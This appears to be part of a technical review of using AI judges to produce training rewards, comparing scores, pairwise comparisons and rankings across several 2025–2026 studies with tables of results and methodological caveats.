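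Separate verdicts can also form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found circles in 5% to 9% of groups of four outputs, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They attribute the circles to random errors, but the judges' errors can't be mostly random. With one prompt, Qwen3-32B chose the right output in 85.7% of comparisons and produced circles in 6.7% of groups. If its errors on the other 14.3% had been independent, about 34% of groups would have contained a circle. Part of the difference comes from ties, which can't complete a circle, and from mistakes between outputs close in quality. Much of the rest probably comes from consistent errors, which put the outputs in the wrong order without contradiction.

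A low rate of circles doesn't prove that the labels are good. Another prompt cut the rate to 2.3%, but accuracy fell to 76.8%. Liu and colleagues explain that cautious prompts lead the judge to declare more ties, which leaves fewer verdicts that can contradict each other.

Scoring outputs one at a time avoids circular preferences but produces many ties. *RewardBench 2* reports that judges asked for ratings from 1 to 10 tend to give several of the four outputs the same rating. A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that GPT-4o gave both outputs the same score in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale.

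The same calls to a judge provide more information if its possible scores are averaged, weighted by the probability it gives each one. Suppose a judge gives output A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and output B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. On a nine-point scale, these averages picked the right output in 72% of the pairs to which GPT-4o had given tied scores. Averaging raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

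Asking the judge to write an explanation before scoring often made its scores worse, because it then put nearly all the probability on one score. When Llama wrote an explanation first, its average scores were right only 72.7% of the time.

Scoring one output at a time doesn't remove position bias either. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, showed that judges favour scores at particular positions in the list of options. When a prompt asks about several criteria, their order also shifts the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error for most models.

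### Scores against comparisons

Whether a judge does better by scoring responses or by comparing them seems to depend on its ability. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results on RewardBench, using the judge's probabilities and the better of two prompts, one that asks for an explanation and one that doesn't. Both methods take two calls per pair, because the judge scores each response separately and makes each comparison in both orders.

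| Judge | One score per output | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.9% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that only a strong judge can benefit from seeing two outputs together. All four judges are now old, and the GPT-4o row is probably the best guide to current judges.

Comparing may work better than rating partly because it spreads the scores out. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested AI reviewers of research papers against human scores. Comparing papers did better than rating them one by one, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration. The comparisons had improved the papers' positions on the scale but not their order. The study cites earlier work in which most of an AI reviewer's ratings were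 6 or 7.

Bunched scores are a particular problem in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model generates several outputs for each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gives every output a 7, the model learns nothing from that prompt, whereas a ranking always separates the outputs.

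Liu and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 prompts with rewards from Qwen3-32B, used as a judge in different ways. They trained the 14-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and the 8-billion-parameter one with a related algorithm. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Source of the reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | WritingBench, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 | 7.95 | 49.2 | 7.65 |
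| One score per output | 48.4 | 8.12 | 50.2 | 7.86 |
| One ranking of all outputs | 49.4 | 8.24 | 50.8 | 8.11 |
| Share of pairs won | 51.6 | 8.44 | 51.9 | 8.39 |
| All pairs, contradictions removed | 52.9 | 8.56 | 52.5 | 8.37 |

Rankings did slightly better than scores, and separate pairs did better than rankings. Other models graded these tests, so the gains don't just reflect Qwen3-32B's biases. The order was less consistent on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. For both policies, single scores did better on its first question than the share of pairs won.

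The last row comes from Liu and colleagues' own method, which finds an order that fits most of the verdicts and discards the verdicts that contradict it. On Arena-Hard, it scores higher than using the simple share of pairs won, by 1.3 points for the larger policy and 0.6 for the smaller one. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of around one point.

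These results don't compare the methods using equal amounts of computation. With eight outputs, comparing every pair takes 28 calls to the judge, while a single ranking takes one. A fairer test would use as much computation for ranking as for the pairwise comparisons, by ranking the same outputs several times in shuffled orders.

The amount of judging matters again during reinforcement learning, because the judge has to assess every new output. *RankBuffer* (2026) reduces it by keeping an ordered list of earlier outputs for each prompt, starting with four from Nectar. The judge places each new output in a gap in this list, using one call per output, and then ranks only the outputs that share a gap. The worst output in the group gets a reward of −1, the best gets +1, and the rest get evenly spaced rewards in between.

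With an 8-billion-parameter policy and eight outputs per prompt, training took about 36,900 judge calls. Scoring every output once would have taken 32,000, and comparing every pair 112,000. The policy averaged 57.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the best policy trained on single scores. It nearly matched the best policy trained with other comparison-based methods, and its training used less than half as many judge tokens.

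However, the same Qwen3 model provided the training rewards and graded all four benchmarks, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's biases would also have scored well. Evenly spaced rewards also give eight almost identical outputs the same spread of rewards as eight very different ones, so the policy learns from small, possibly random differences as strongly as from large ones.

### Reward models that score a group together

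An ordinary reward model scores each output separately. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for questions about images and videos that processes a prompt and all its outputs in a single pass and returns a reward for each output. The network processes its input from left to right, so it has access to the earlier outputs when it processes each one, but not the later ones. They shuffled the outputs during training to stop the model from favouring a position.

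The training loss uses only the top choice. Yang and colleagues compared this model with one that scored outputs separately and learned from the Bradley–Terry loss, using the same base models and a subset of 73,000 training examples:

| Base model and scoring | Best of four, images | Best of four, video | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 4B, together | 52.5% | 47.1% | 64.8% |
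| Molmo2 4B, separately | 41.2% | 37.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, together | 58.8% | 47.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, separately | 49.6% | 40.6% | 63.0% |

Joint scoring was clearly better than separate scoring at finding the best of four outputs. Results on pairs were mixed. With Qwen3-VL, separate scoring was 2 to 4 points better on all three image benchmarks that use pairs. Joint scoring was faster because the network processed the image or video only once. With four outputs, it was up to 3.9 times as fast on video and about twice as fast on images.

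Joint scoring also gave better results in training. After GRPO with joint scoring, the policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended questions about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. With separate scoring it reached 55.8%, the best result Yang and colleagues got from several configurations. They attribute the difference to the direct comparison between outputs, but the separate reward model was also less accurate, which could explain much of the gap.

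Yang and colleagues also tried the Plackett–Luce loss on complete rankings. It averaged 63.8%, a point below the top-choice loss, although a full ranking holds more information. Two of the six benchmarks test only whether the model finds the best output, which is what the top-choice loss trains it to do.

An output's joint reward can change when the other outputs scored with it change. This is not a problem in GRPO, which compares rewards only within a group, but it makes the rewards less suitable for filtering a dataset with a fixed cut-off.

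### Ranking images to train a robot

In August 2026, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tested AI rankings on tasks where a simulator can check success. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each of 182 rounds, the arm made one new attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged four sets of images drawn at random from all attempts so far. The model was told to judge visible progress, such as how far the drawer was open. A small image network learned a reward from these labels, and the arm trained on that reward.

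The sets contained two, three, four or five images. The researchers trained on the rankings either with the Plackett–Luce loss or by splitting them into pairs. Each of these methods used about 728 judge calls. An older pairwise method, RL-VLM-F, used 1,456, because the judge first described the two images and then chose between them in a second call. The table gives average success rates over five runs:

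| Labels and loss | Open drawer | Close door | Press button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| Rankings of 3, split | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
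| Rankings of 4, split | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| Rankings of 5, split | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
| Ideal feedback | 86% | 100% | 88% | 91% |

Counted in pair equivalents, 728 rankings of four images carry as much information as about 2,800 comparisons. But they raised average success by only 3 to 5 points over 728 pairs, and rankings of three or five images did worse than pairs. The standard errors on individual results were as high as 22 points, so none of these differences is reliable. Comparing the methods at an equal number of calls also favours rankings, because a call with four images costs more than a call with two.

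The researchers emphasise that at least one length of ranking kept up with or beat the other methods on every task. Picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results makes rankings look better than they are. On the drawer task, both pairwise methods beat every Plackett–Luce result. The only significance tests at this budget compared the Plackett–Luce loss with splitting, and no difference remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

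The study does not report how accurate the judge's labels were. Longer lists may have caused the judge to make more mistakes, or the labels may have been accurate and the training too variable to show their value.

The choice of images had a much larger effect than the format. With only one ranking of three images per round, the arm opened the drawer in 27% of tests when the images were random and in 93% when they showed different stages of progress. This comparison covered only three runs, but the result is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that outputs close in quality make poor training pairs. The researchers did not try the same selection with pairs, so the result isn't evidence that rankings work better than pairs.

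The study is weak evidence about language models. The images showed progress towards a single visible goal, whereas two essays can differ in accuracy, style and length at once. The reward network also learned one task at a time, while a language reward model must work on prompts it has never seen. Its most useful lesson for language models is that extra information in a label may not produce a better policy, particularly when the items are badly chosen.

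### What developers report using

Published accounts suggest that developers mainly ask AI judges to compare pairs of responses. Liu and colleagues call this the de facto standard for training on AI feedback and name Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as models that used it.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) describes a judge that produces a more detailed label, consisting of a helpfulness score for each of two outputs and a choice of the better one. The developers trained this judge by reinforcement learning on about 263,000 examples, showing each pair in both orders. The judge earned 4 points for choosing the right output and lost points for scores that were inaccurate or contradicted its choice.

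The scores were useful because the judge often could not learn from the choice alone. In 78% of groups, the judge chose the same output in every sampled verdict, so every verdict earned the same points for the choice. The penalty for inaccurate scores still separated better verdicts from worse ones. As training continued, the judge's scores became better calibrated, but its choices did not become more accurate.

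These reports may not be typical, since Lambert notes that large technology companies often keep leading research hidden. He describes preference training as one of three main parts of post-training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. He says preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, so AI judges often give labels that no program can check.
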